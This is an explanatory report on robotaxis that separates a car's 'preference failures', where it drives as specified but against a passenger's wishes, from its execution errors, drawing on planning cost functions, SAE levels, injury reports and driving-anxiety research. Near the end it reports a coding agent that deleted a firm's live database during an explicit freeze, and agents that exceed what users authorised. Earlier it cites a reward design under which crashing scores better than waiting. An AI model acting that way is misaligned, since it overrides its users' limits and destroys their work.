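# When an Automated Vehicle Drives as Specified but Against Its Passenger's Preferences

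## How an automated car chooses its actions

An automated vehicle does all of the driving, at least in some conditions, and the person inside is a passenger during that time. It can drive exactly as its developers intended and still do something its passenger does not want. Suppose a driverless taxi on a motorway comes up behind a slower lorry. The neighbouring lane is free, so the taxi signals, moves out, passes the lorry with safe gaps in front and behind, and moves back in. It breaks no law and steers smoothly throughout. But the passenger, who fears both lorries and motorways, grips the seat until the lorry is far behind, and would gladly have arrived later to avoid overtaking it.

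The ride is invented, but the service existed until recently. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering trips on freeways (American motorways) in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). At the launch, Jacobs described in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* how the cars merged, changed lanes and left the freeway with no human at the wheel. A year later, riders could hail freeway trips in five American markets. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended the trips everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Overtaking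 the lorry is a different kind of problem from those incidents, because it goes wrong only because of who is in the car, whereas driving into an active construction zone is wrong whoever the passenger is.

### From sensing to control

In the traditional design, which engineers call a modular architecture, a separate piece of software handles each step of driving. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

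Sensing collects raw measurements. The taxi's cameras record colour and texture, its lidar (a laser scanner) measures distances and builds a three-dimensional map, and its radar measures the lorry's distance and speed, even in bad weather. Satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the taxi. The software combines the readings because each sensor has its own weaknesses.

Perception turns the measurements into a list of things on the road. *Your Ride, Your Rules* (Bao and Li, 2025) describes a design in which each listed object has a class or identifier, a distance, a speed and a location. The lorry is listed as a large vehicle in the taxi's lane, moving more slowly than the taxi. Bao and Li complain that current automated vehicles respond mainly to outside traffic and treat the people in them as passive occupants. In such a car, the data used in the later steps includes nothing about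 the passenger's hands gripping the seat.

In the prediction step, the software estimates where everything in the list will be over the next few seconds. Here it predicts that the lorry will keep its lane and speed, and that a car some way back in the overtaking lane will not catch up before the taxi has finished overtaking. If it predicted that the lorry was about to pull out, the later steps would have different results.

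Planning produces the overtake. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides it into route, behaviour and trajectory planning. Route planning happens before the lorry comes into view. Waymo's service, according to Jacobs, used a freeway when that was clearly faster, so a rule about journey time can put a frightened passenger on a motorway. Behaviour planning then selects among actions such as following, changing lanes and yielding. Here the taxi can stay behind the lorry or pass it. Trajectory planning works out the exact path for the selected behaviour, as a series of timed positions.

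Hu and colleagues write that a planner would ideally solve behaviour and trajectory together, but that this requires heavy computation and developers often use simple rules to narrow the problem first. The overtake may therefore come from a rule (change lanes if the vehicle ahead is slow and the next lane is clear) or from a comparison of scores. In both cases, the developers fixed the basis of the choice long before this passenger got in.

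Control carries out the plan by converting the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. It also measures how far the car has strayed from the planned path and continuously corrects the difference. How smoothly the taxi changes lanes depends partly on this step and partly on how gentle the planned path is.

Of the five steps, only planning contains the decision the passenger would object to. The sensors, object list, forecasts and steering could all have been just as good if the taxi had stayed behind the lorry.

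### Constraints and costs

Planners commonly treat the choice of a trajectory as an optimisation problem. Hu and colleagues give the general form. The planner divides the next stretch of time into steps and looks for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost $J$, where

$$J = c(s_1,a_1) + c(s_2,a_2) + \dots + c(s_{N-1},a_{N-1}) + c_{end}(s_N)$$

subject to

$$s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\qquad s_{min}\le s_k\le s_{max},\qquad a_{min}\le a_k\le a_{max},\qquad s_k\in S_{free}.$$

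Here $s_k$ is the state of the car at step $k$, such as its position and speed, and $a_k$ is the command at that step, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. The function $f$ describes how the car physically responds to a command. "Min" and "max" mark the lower and upper limits on states and commands, and $S_{free}$ is the space in which the car touches nothing. The cost function $J$ scores each possible manoeuvre by summing a cost $c$ over every step and adding a final term, $c_{end}$, for the state in which the manoeuvre ends.

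Everything after "subject to" is a hard constraint. The planner discards any manoeuvre that breaks one, however well it would have scored. For the taxi, that rules out any path that clips the lorry or demands sharper steering than the limits allow. The taxi can still stay behind the lorry, pass it at once, or wait and pass it later, and it can do each of these gently or briskly. The cost function ranks the remaining manoeuvres, and the planner picks the one with the lowest total.

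What goes into the total varies. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms that researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Their subject is the reward, which a system tries to make as large as possible. A cost is the same thing with the sign reversed, and they note that the faults they found apply to the objective functions of modular planners too. Written as a cost, a common form is a weighted sum:

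$$J = w_{safety}C_{safety} + w_{progress}C_{progress} + w_{comfort}C_{comfort} + w_{rules}C_{rules}$$

Each $C$ measures how badly a manoeuvre does on one objective, and each $w$ is a preference weight that sets how much that objective counts. If the weight on progress doubles, the same number of seconds behind the lorry counts twice as much against the manoeuvre.

Progress terms usually score speed or distance covered, or penalise the gap between the car's speed and a target, which developers often take from the speed limit. The total penalty for that gap grows for as long as the car waits behind a slow lorry. Three of the reward functions in the review directly reward the system for overtaking, and two of those have no comfort term. These examples show that developers can deliberately build in a readiness to overtake, but because they are research systems, they don't indicate the weights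 used in a commercial taxi.

Comfort terms typically penalise hard acceleration and braking, or jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch, as when a car brakes suddenly. Firm braking causes little jerk if it builds up gradually. The taxi's overtake was smooth, so it would score well on these terms.

Another common quantity is the time gap to the vehicle ahead, or headway, which is the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's own speed. A car moving at 25 metres per second and following 50 metres behind another has a time gap of two seconds. Time to collision instead divides the distance by the speed at which the two vehicles are closing. If both travel at the same speed, the time gap may be uncomfortably short even though no collision is approaching. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore regard time to collision as the better sign that a situation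 needs an immediate response.

Developers also decide which rules are hard constraints and which are penalties to be weighed against other goals. None of the publications in the review enforces speed limits strictly. They penalise speeding by its degree, so a large enough gain in progress could outweigh the penalty for speeding slightly. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the system may earn a higher reward by crashing than by waiting, because the penalties for standing still eventually exceed the penalty for the crash. A hard constraint against collisions would rule out that choice.

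Strictly ranking the objectives is another way to prevent such trades. The planner works through them in order of importance, with a threshold for each, and needs no weights between them. However, someone must still tune the thresholds by hand, and the method cannot represent two objectives of equal rank.

Developers either tune the weights by hand or infer them from recordings of expert drivers, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, hand-tuning lacks clear guidelines, and inference needs varied data and a lot of computing. They add that, with either method, the best weights may differ from one context or manoeuvre to another.

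### Drivers, passengers and the SAE levels

The person in the car may or may not be able to do anything about a manoeuvre they dislike. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association developed with the International Organization for Standardization, provides the usual vocabulary for describing this. It sorts driving automation into six levels by how the human and the system divide the work.

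At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human remains the driver and supervises. Supervision in SAE International's sense includes responding when the system does something inappropriate. At Level 3 the system does the driving while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures, but it operates only within limited conditions. Level 5 removes those limits. At Levels 4 and 5 the people in the car are passengers, with no role in operating the vehicle, while the system is engaged.

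In a Level 2 car, a driver who hates passing lorries can cancel the same overtake, because a system at that level disengages as soon as the driver asks. The taxi is a Level 4 vehicle, and its passenger may be able to request a stop. For vehicles without driver controls, SAE International gives the example of an emergency lever that makes the car either pull onto an adjacent shoulder or stop in its path. This is a poor remedy for a passenger who is afraid of lorries on motorways and only wanted to stay behind this one, because it ends the ride or leaves them parked beside the traffic.

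Under the taxonomy, the decision to overtake also belongs to the system. The taxonomy separates strategic decisions (whether, when and where to travel, and by which route) from tactical ones, and it includes whether and when to overtake as an example of a tactical decision. The user makes the strategic decisions, although a ride-hailing fleet may automate some of them. Tactical decisions are part of driving, which the system does at Level 4.

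The limited conditions of Level 4 are called the operational design domain. They are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive itself. One of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and where road markings are well maintained. SAE's examples concern the road, the place, the weather and the time of day, but not the state of the passenger. If the taxi's domain includes this motorway at this speed in this weather, the taxi is inside its domain, however frightened its passenger is.

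### What "as specified" means

In this report, a specification is everything the developers have stated that the system must do or optimise: rules, limits, objectives and their weights. The taxi works as specified if it is inside its operational design domain, perceives the scene correctly, breaks no constraint, selects the manoeuvre that its rules and cost function favour, and carries it out accurately. SAE International similarly has the manufacturer determine a system's requirements and operating characteristics, and defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from performing according to "design intention". By that definition, nothing failed during the overtake, although the design may still not have suited the passenger.

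The specification is harder to identify in a learned planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the field's move from separate modules to systems that developers train around the final driving behaviour. Such a system may contain no line of code about when to pass a lorry. In imitation learning, developers adjust a neural network until its driving differs as little as possible from that of recorded human drivers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Part of the specification therefore lies in the choice of recordings or in the reward. If the recorded drivers pass lorries whenever the next lane is clear, a network that does the same is working as specified.

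One car often uses both kinds of specification. Hu and colleagues report that developers mostly use learned methods for the higher-level choices and keep conventional methods underneath as a safety layer. A network may then propose the overtake, while other software checks whether explicit constraints allow the proposed path.

When a car with a learned driving system does something odd in a rare situation, it may be impossible to tell whether it departed from its specification or followed a part of it that no one had examined. Recordings cannot cover every situation, and Kapse notes that the source of an error in a system trained from end to end is often difficult to find. The lorry is an easier case, because passing a slow vehicle on a clear motorway is ordinary driving, and a planner trained to drive like ordinary people will presumably do it.

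## Preference failures and execution errors

An execution error occurs when the car departs from its specification by misperceiving the scene, making a plan that breaks its own rules, or failing to carry out its plan. A preference failure occurs when the car meets its specification but acts against what this passenger needs or wants in this situation. The taxi passed the lorry cleanly with a frightened passenger in the back, which was a preference failure. If it had clipped the lorry because it misjudged the gap, that would have been an execution error.

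Four questions tell the two apart:

1. Did the car perceive the scene correctly?
2. Did its plan meet its rules?
3. Did it carry out the plan?
4. Did the action still conflict with a need of the passenger that the specification leaves out?

A case is a preference failure if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the answer is no for perception, planning or control, it is an execution error, regardless of how the passenger felt about the ride.

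Forecasts belong under perception. No software can know that a lorry driver is about to change lanes on a whim, so a wrong forecast is an error only if it was worse than the specification requires. A false detection of what is already in front of the sensors is always an error, although developers may tolerate a certain number per thousand miles. The "rules" in the planning question are the whole basis of the choice, including the cost function and its weights.

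The passenger question has two conditions. First, the specification must omit the passenger's need or understate how strong it is for that person. Second, the car must have had a safe and lawful alternative that respected the need, as the taxi did because it could have stayed behind the lorry. Without the second condition, any passenger who wanted a taxi to speed could claim a preference failure when it did not. If every passenger would object to the manoeuvre, the specification is bad regardless of who was in the car.

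Engineers make a similar distinction between verification and validation. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss et al., 2020) describes verification as ensuring that a system conforms to its requirements, and validation as ensuring that it meets its stakeholders' needs. The overtake would pass verification but fail validation. However, developers normally validate a product before release for its users as a group, whereas the four questions concern one manoeuvre and one passenger.

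The passenger can answer only the last question. From the back seat, a sudden stop for a child behind a parked van can feel the same as a sudden stop for no reason. The answers to the other questions are in the car's logs, which the company holds.

### Sudden stops and injured test drivers

Recent reports about robotaxis show how execution errors can affect the people inside. In September 2026 the news site TechCrunch published an analysis of injuries to test drivers, who ride in automated vehicles that are not yet ready to operate without a human. The analysis used data that companies had supplied to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, which summarises the findings, reports that drivers for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox suffered whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden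 manoeuvres in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

The total is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* puts it at more than 20, while Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports dozens and adds that the dataset is incomplete, largely because OSHA requires companies to report so little. Some injuries were serious. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, mentions months-long absences from work, and BGR describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days.

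Zoox drivers said the cars sometimes braked abruptly for road debris that did not exist. Engineers call this phantom braking. Of the four questions, it fails the one about perception. The car may have planned correctly for the debris it detected and braked exactly as planned, but the stop is still an execution error because the debris was not there.

The stop in Phoenix is harder to classify. BGR calls it unexplained and reports at least two others with no clear reason, so Waymo's system may have misperceived an obstacle. Without the logs, nobody outside the company can tell which question would be answered no, or whether any would.

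Zoox cars also stopped suddenly in what the company calls a "nogo" event, when an internal problem shuts down the automated system entirely. The developers may have specified the stop for such an emergency, in which case the execution error is the internal problem that caused the shutdown.

In reply, Waymo called safety its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said that the injuries were minimal relative to the millions of miles of testing, and that hard braking is sometimes necessary. Zoox is right about braking, so an injury alone doesn't prove an execution error. These reports also provide little evidence of how often paying riders get hurt, because the injured people were working in test vehicles. Some of those vehicles were Toyota Highlanders with added sensors, according to Gizmodo.

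A neck injury from a stop for imaginary debris is wrong whoever the passenger is, even someone who enjoys being driven hard, and the same is true of the drive into the construction zone. Such stops also endanger people outside the car. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind. Engadget reported that Tesla faced a four-year NHTSA investigation into phantom braking.

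A car can also stop for an object that is real but harmless. Engadget cites research from the University of California, Irvine, which found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the side of the road. Suppose a car stops for an empty cardboard box on the verge. If the software classified the box as a hazard, the car misperceived the scene. If it recognised an empty box, but a rule required it to stop for anything that close to the lane, then perception, planning and control all worked and the fault is in the rule. This still isn't a preference failure, because every passenger would object to the stop.

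Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* analyzes 78 crashes that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers made most of the serious mistakes it describes. When a Waymo did err, it was almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Excessive caution can come from a false detection or from a rule that the car followed perfectly. Because the two need different repairs, distinguishing execution errors from preference failures may matter a great deal.

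A company whose cars still brake for no reason has more urgent problems than passenger preferences. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that worries about misspecified objectives presume the industry can build systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, and that many deployed systems don't work. Robotaxis now complete enough ordinary trips for both execution errors and preference failures to matter, but it is sensible to find out whether the car did what it was supposed to do before asking whether that suited the passenger.

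### Harder cases

The table applies the test to the lorry and to four other cases.

| Case | Perceived the scene? | Plan met the rules? | Carried out the plan? | Conflict with a need left out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a lorry with a passenger who fears lorries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preference failure |
| Braking hard for an object that is not there | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Execution error |
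| Braking hard for a real pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| Taking the motorway with a passenger who fears motorways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preference failure |
| Overtaking although the passenger chose a "calm" setting that forbids it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Execution error |

A pedestrian steps into the road and the car brakes as hard as it can. The passenger lurches into the seat belt and feels sick for the rest of the trip. This is not a preference failure, because gentler braking would have risked hitting the pedestrian.

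The test applies separately to each decision in a ride. A few seconds before braking hard, the car chose how fast to pass a crowded kerb. Going slower was safe and lawful, and might have made the hard stop unnecessary. If hard braking terrifies this passenger and the specification doesn't account for that, the choice of speed may have been a preference failure even though the braking was not.

The conflict can also arise before the car sets off, when the route planner chooses a motorway although the passenger would prefer an available slower road. The planner uses a map and traffic data instead of camera images, interprets them correctly, and follows its rule about journey time. This is as clear a preference failure as the overtake, and it is probably easier to prevent because the passenger could have chosen the route without time pressure.

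Now suppose the app did offer an "avoid motorways" option, but it was buried three menus down and the passenger never found it. The developers had anticipated the need, but the specification for this trip still didn't include the preference, so the result is the same. Fixing this requires changing the app but not the planner. Tolmeijer and colleagues would class this as a design failure, because they include cases where users don't know about a function they should have known about.

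Developers can offer preset driving styles. Suppose one of them, "calm", rules out overtaking unless the vehicle ahead has almost stopped, and the passenger chooses it. The taxi still overtakes the lorry, which is travelling at a steady 80 kilometres per hour, because a software fault kept the passenger's choice from reaching the planner. The passenger suffers the same overtake as the passenger without the setting, but this one is an execution error because the preference is now in the specification and the plan broke the car's own rules.

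Once the passenger's wish becomes a "calm" setting, an engineer can test it by switching the setting on, putting a simulated lorry in front of the car and checking that the car stays behind. The passenger also has a plainer complaint if the car overtakes, because the company promised something and the car didn't do it.

Whether an overtake in "calm" mode is a preference failure or an execution error depends largely on what the developers said the setting does. If "calm" only softens acceleration and steering, the car may overtake gently and still be within its specification. A passenger who took the word to mean "no overtaking" has then suffered a preference failure and was also misled by the label. If "calm" only lowers the weight on progress, the penalty for waiting may still grow large enough for the formula to favor overtaking, and the overtake is again as specified. The formula weighs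 the passenger's wish against time at the same rate whether the passenger has a mild dislike of overtaking or a phobia.

The less a developer specifies about how the car should treat passengers, the fewer execution errors it can make with them. A taxi that offers no passenger settings, for example, can't fail to follow one. Counting execution errors therefore makes a thin specification look better than it is, and a low count is not evidence that the ride suits its passengers.

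### Older and newer ways of sorting failures

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason set out the best-known classification of error, which was made for people. It distinguishes slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. In a slip, attention fails and the action comes out wrong, as when a driver reaches for the indicator and switches on the wipers. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the action goes to plan, but the plan is wrong for the goal. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule.

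Failures of control resemble slips, and a setting that vanishes halfway through a trip is something like a lapse. The overtake comes closest to a mistake, because the car followed the plan and the plan was wrong. But in Reason's categories, the plan and the goal belong to the same person. In the taxi, the developers decided how the car drives and the passenger wants to arrive without being terrified, so nobody may have made a mistake by their own standards. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the related objection that one framework built on Reason's taxonomy doesn't account for the interaction between a human and a robot.

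Their own classification covers failures that reduce a user's trust in a robot. It is based on whether the system was meant to act as it did and whether, in retrospect, it should have. In a System failure, the robot did something nobody intended, such as stopping in the middle of a room for no reason. In a Design failure, it acted as intended but, in hindsight, should not have. In an Expectation failure, it was right to act as intended, but the user expected something else. The fourth category, User failures, covers cases in which a person does something they are not supposed to do.

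In Tolmeijer and colleagues' terms, an execution error is a System failure. The overtake falls between Design and Expectation, because whether the taxi should, in hindsight, have overtaken the lorry depends on the passenger. It should not have done so with this passenger, but could well have with most others. Tolmeijer and colleagues limit Design failures to a system's target audience, but the audience for a robotaxi is anyone who can hail one, including people who fear lorries. A preference failure can also occur when the vehicle does what the passenger expected, since someone who dreads overtaking may expect it throughout the approach to the lorry.

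In their risk table for robots in general, an action that the user did not expect gets the maximum score of 4 for its impact on trust, while a software failure gets 3. They rate software failures as more frequent, so those score higher overall. Still, by their scoring, a robot that works as intended can damage a user's trust more than one with a software failure.

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of how AI systems apologise, distinguishes several kinds of misalignment between a system and its user. They may have different goals, or they may share a goal but differ over the approach. The system may misread its instructions, or the user may expect more than the system can do. The taxi and its passenger share a destination but differ over the approach, which in this scheme is a separate problem from misunderstanding where the passenger wants to go.

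Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, disagree about whether to call an outcome an automation failure when every part of the system worked. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification in 2023 that includes "systemic automation failures". Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, agrees that such cases are real but doubts that the label helps. She writes that people generally take automation failure to mean performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation, and asks who sets that expectation and who decides whether the system met it. Her example of parts that fail together is a hospital ward where the combined alarms from several health monitors are so frequent that staff tire of responding, which leads to medical errors.

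Chiou worries mainly about blame. After an accident, the label "automation failure" leads investigators to focus on the technology, while "human performance challenges" leads them to focus on the operator and the operator's training. Both labels make it easy to overlook an organisation that knew of the problem and did nothing. "Preference failure" carries a similar risk, because a careless reader could think the preference is the defect and the passenger ought to be braver. The term describes a conflict between a person and a specification, and only the developers can rewrite the specification. Chiou would also rather let labels overlap than force each case into one category. Overlapping labels suit the route option hidden three menus down, which is both a fault of the app and a conflict with the passenger.

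Two taxonomies from 2026 cover AI agents, software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. They are closer to the passenger's situation than the older work because they start with the person who delegated the task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define a delegation failure as behaviour that departs from the user's expectations of how the agent should carry out the task. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts, found 4,367 that described at least one such failure, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. They observe that agents can pass their developers' evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work. They also cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded what they had authorised, even when they rated the result a success. An anxious passenger might similarly regret letting the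 vehicle drive, even after arriving on time.

Most of the posts came from programmers, and coding agents differ greatly from cars, but the categories transfer well enough to distinguish the lorry case from the "calm" case. Mittal and colleagues define an instruction violation as an agent disregarding an explicit instruction, and these violations made up 13% of the 6,623 failures they counted. A car that overtakes with "calm" switched on commits an instruction violation. The car in the original overtake did not, because its passenger gave no instruction except a destination.

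The two schemes disagree about a case in which a passenger says "please don't overtake" to a taxi that cannot act on speech, and the taxi overtakes. Under Mittal and colleagues' scheme, the taxi has ignored an instruction. Under the four questions, the overtake is a preference failure, and the taxi has met its specification because the developers never stated that it must respond to such requests. A company could therefore report no execution errors while its passengers reported that the car ignored them, and both reports would be accurate.

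In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents documented in public records and found 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents breaks down. Their definition requires negative consequences for someone but not a departure from a specification, so it covers both execution errors and preference failures. They mainly ask what the person could know, see, stop or undo.

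The category of insufficient control, which applied to 81 of the incidents, includes agents that did not observe limits set in advance. One of them, a coding agent made by Replit, deleted a firm's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The category also includes products where the only way to stop one unwanted behaviour is to turn off the whole capability. Like SAE International's emergency lever, the "Pull Over" command that Engadget describes in Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis can only end the ride.

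### What the safety standards cover

Carmakers already use two international standards relevant to these failures. ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), covers functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It applies, for example, if a failing brake controller stops the taxi on the motorway. Developers list the hazards that a malfunction could create and rate each by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be.

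ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise from the limits of sensors or algorithms, or from an inadequate specification, when nothing has broken. In phantom braking, a standard example, a working radar picks up a reflection from a metal sign, and the software mistakes it for a stationary car and applies the brakes.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide failures differently from the distinction between execution errors and preference failures. A false detection is an execution error under the four questions, but ISO 26262 covers it if a damaged sensor caused it, and ISO 21448 covers it if it came from a sensor that was working properly. The rule that stops a car for a cardboard box is not an execution error, but ISO 21448 covers it as an inadequate specification if the stop could hurt someone.

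That proviso excludes the frightened passenger. Both standards are about harm, which ISO 26262 defines as physical injury or damage to people's health, and ISO 21448 adopts its vocabulary. A few minutes of terror is not a physical injury. One could argue that a ride that causes a lasting panic disorder damages the passenger's health, and the wording doesn't rule that out. But the severity scale in ISO 26262 runs from no injuries to fatal ones, so it has no suitable rating for "passenger distressed by overtaking", and the standard requires no special measures for hazards in the lowest class.

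ISO 21448 can cover passenger distress indirectly, because it also tells developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A panicking passenger might try to open a door at speed, or pull an emergency lever that stops the car in a motorway lane. A developer who knows that some riders panic near lorries arguably ought to include these physical hazards. Even then, the standard addresses the hazard, not the distress itself. If the passenger suffers quietly, as most presumably will, a car can overtake every lorry on the route and still comply with both standards.

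### Is it only a matter of taste?

Someone may object that a clash of taste isn't a failure. People disagree about music and cabin temperature, and a taxi that plays a song its passenger dislikes hasn't malfunctioned. The company sold a safe trip and delivered it. If every unwelcome moment counts as a failure, the word stops being useful, and engineers will spend their time on minor complaints.

A definition of preference failure that counted every sign of passenger annoyance would be too broad. Raji and colleagues considered defining a working AI product as one that meets its stakeholders' expectations, but rejected that definition for the same reason. Mittal and colleagues excluded general complaints, such as "the agent is annoying," from their data.

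However, Raji and colleagues also rejected the definition the objector needs, that a product is functional if it lives up to its vendor's claims. They found it incomplete because the specification a vendor chooses may not be enough to solve the problem at hand. A taxi is meant to get a particular person somewhere in a state they can accept. Showing that the vehicle did what its vendor specified establishes that perception, planning and control worked as intended, but not that the ride was acceptable to the passenger.

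How much a passenger would give up to avoid something they dislike also varies. The passenger with the lorry would gladly have arrived later, but someone who finds overtaking slightly vulgar would probably not give up five minutes to prevent it. Driving anxiety ranges from mild discomfort to a phobia, and someone with a phobia can't put up with an overtake the way they could put up with a dull song.

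Calling the overtake a failure does not imply that anyone is at fault. The company can hardly be blamed the first time its car overtakes a lorry against a new passenger's preferences. If the passenger has complained after each of three rides and the car does the same on the fourth, the company has much less excuse, even though the car has behaved identically every time.

None of this sharply separates a taste from a need. A passenger's willingness to give up time is a rough guide, but it can mislead. For example, a passenger on the way to a dying relative may accept an overtake that terrifies them rather than lose time.

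## Driving anxiety, perceived risk and comfort

A passenger who grips the seat while a taxi overtakes a lorry may have a phobia or a milder anxiety about traffic. They may just think this gap is too small, or feel carsick. Researchers often count all of these as discomfort, but each requires a different change to the ride. A smoother lane change can reduce carsickness, but it does little for someone afraid of being next to a lorry.

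### Driving phobia and driving anxiety

Driving anxiety is fear or marked unease about driving or being driven. In *Scared behind the wheel*, Hempel, Taylor and colleagues describe it as ranging from reluctance to phobia.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a specific phobia as a lasting fear of a particular object or situation that is out of proportion to the danger. The person avoids the object or situation or endures it with intense fear, and the fear causes serious distress or interferes with ordinary life. Someone who turns down a job because the commute includes a motorway could fit that definition, but someone who would just rather not drive in the dark probably doesn't.

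Questionnaires can support the diagnosis. Fischer, Schröder and colleagues (2021) developed a five-item one in German, based on the DSM-5 criteria. It covers the emotions, thoughts and bodily symptoms of the fear, how much the person avoids driving, and how much the fear impairs their life. In the first of two studies, they gave it to 810 people recruited outside clinics.

*Driving-related fear*, a review by Taylor, Deane and Podd (2002), found that researchers had trouble fitting this fear into diagnostic categories. One person may avoid motorways because they dread having a panic attack far from an exit, while another may relive a crash. The review also reports that the fear can develop without a crash and be just as strong. A taxi company that asked riders only about past accidents would therefore miss many who are afraid.

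Driving phobias are fairly rare. Becker and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 1.1% of people have one at some point in their lives. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* cites a survey of 124,902 adults in 25 countries, in which 7.4% had had a specific phobia of any kind at some time and 5.5% had had one within the past year.

Milder anxiety is much more common, although the figures depend on whom researchers ask and how. Massey University's *Survey finds anxious drivers rule on NZ roads* describes a questionnaire that psychologist Joanne Taylor sent to 1,500 registered New Zealand voters, 441 of whom replied. Medical Xpress' *Driving anxiety experienced by many older adults, new research reveals* (2018) covers a later survey of older New Zealand drivers. Hempel and colleagues give figures for "young older adults", and *Wanna drive?* reports on a convenience sample,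 meaning people who were easy to reach.

| Source | People | Mild anxiety | Moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey University | 441 registered voters | 52% | 16% |
| Medical Xpress | 1,170 drivers aged 65 and over | 27% | 10.7% |
| Hempel and colleagues | Young older adults | 20% | 6% |
| *Wanna drive?* | 100 people from the community | Not given | 8% |

The 52% is the least reliable number in the table. Fewer than a third of the voters replied, and people who are anxious about driving may have been more likely to respond. The last column varies less. If robotaxi riders resembled these groups, between 6% and 16% of them would have at least moderate driving anxiety. But riders may differ from these groups. The University of Otago reports that in the survey of drivers over 65, those with moderate to severe anxiety drove less often and for shorter distances, and used other means of transport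 more. Driverless taxis could be one of those other means, so their riders might include a larger share of anxious people than the driving population does. The university also reports some degree of anxiety in 47.2% of the women and 28.4% of the men in that survey.

These surveys mostly asked about driving, but the taxi's passenger is riding. *Determining how individuals manage their driving anxiety* notes that a phobia can affect someone as a driver or as a passenger. The Driving and Riding Avoidance Scale asks about both. When 437 New Zealanders completed it for *Measuring Anxiety-Related Avoidance with the Driving and Riding Avoidance Scale (DRAS)* (2018), their answers formed two clusters, one linking avoidance of traffic with general avoidance of driving and the other linking avoidance of riding with avoidance of bad weather. Reluctance to ride is thus partly separate from reluctance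 to drive in traffic, and a survey of drivers can miss it. In *Prevalence of Motion Sickness Among Saudi Residents*, 18 of 349 people (about 5%) said they feared riding in moving vehicles, which gives a rough indication of how common this reluctance is.

### Perceived risk and physical discomfort

Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation feels at a given moment. It can rise and fall within seconds, whereas driving anxiety lasts for months or years. Nearly everyone who rides in cars perceives some risk at times, so a prevalence figure would mean little.

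Researchers measure comfort by having passengers rate the ride continuously. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people did this in a simulator that drove in either a calm or a dynamic style. Their ratings worsened as the car cornered and braked, then recovered, sometimes to positive comfort. In some rides a pedestrian crossed the road, which doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style but made no difference with the calm style.

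Measured risk, which is calculated from quantities such as time to collision, may not match the risk the passenger feels. When the taxi passes the lorry with safe gaps, the measured risk is low, but the passenger sees the lorry's wheels a couple of metres from the window and feels at risk. A passenger absorbed in a phone can also feel no danger when the car behind fails to brake, even though the measured risk is high.

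Physical discomfort includes motion sickness, lurching, noise and heat. Researchers measure motion sickness with symptom questionnaires. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) recruited 42 people for the simulator study in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, and ten of them had to stop early because they felt sick. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary cars, because a simulator's movements never quite match what is on its screens.

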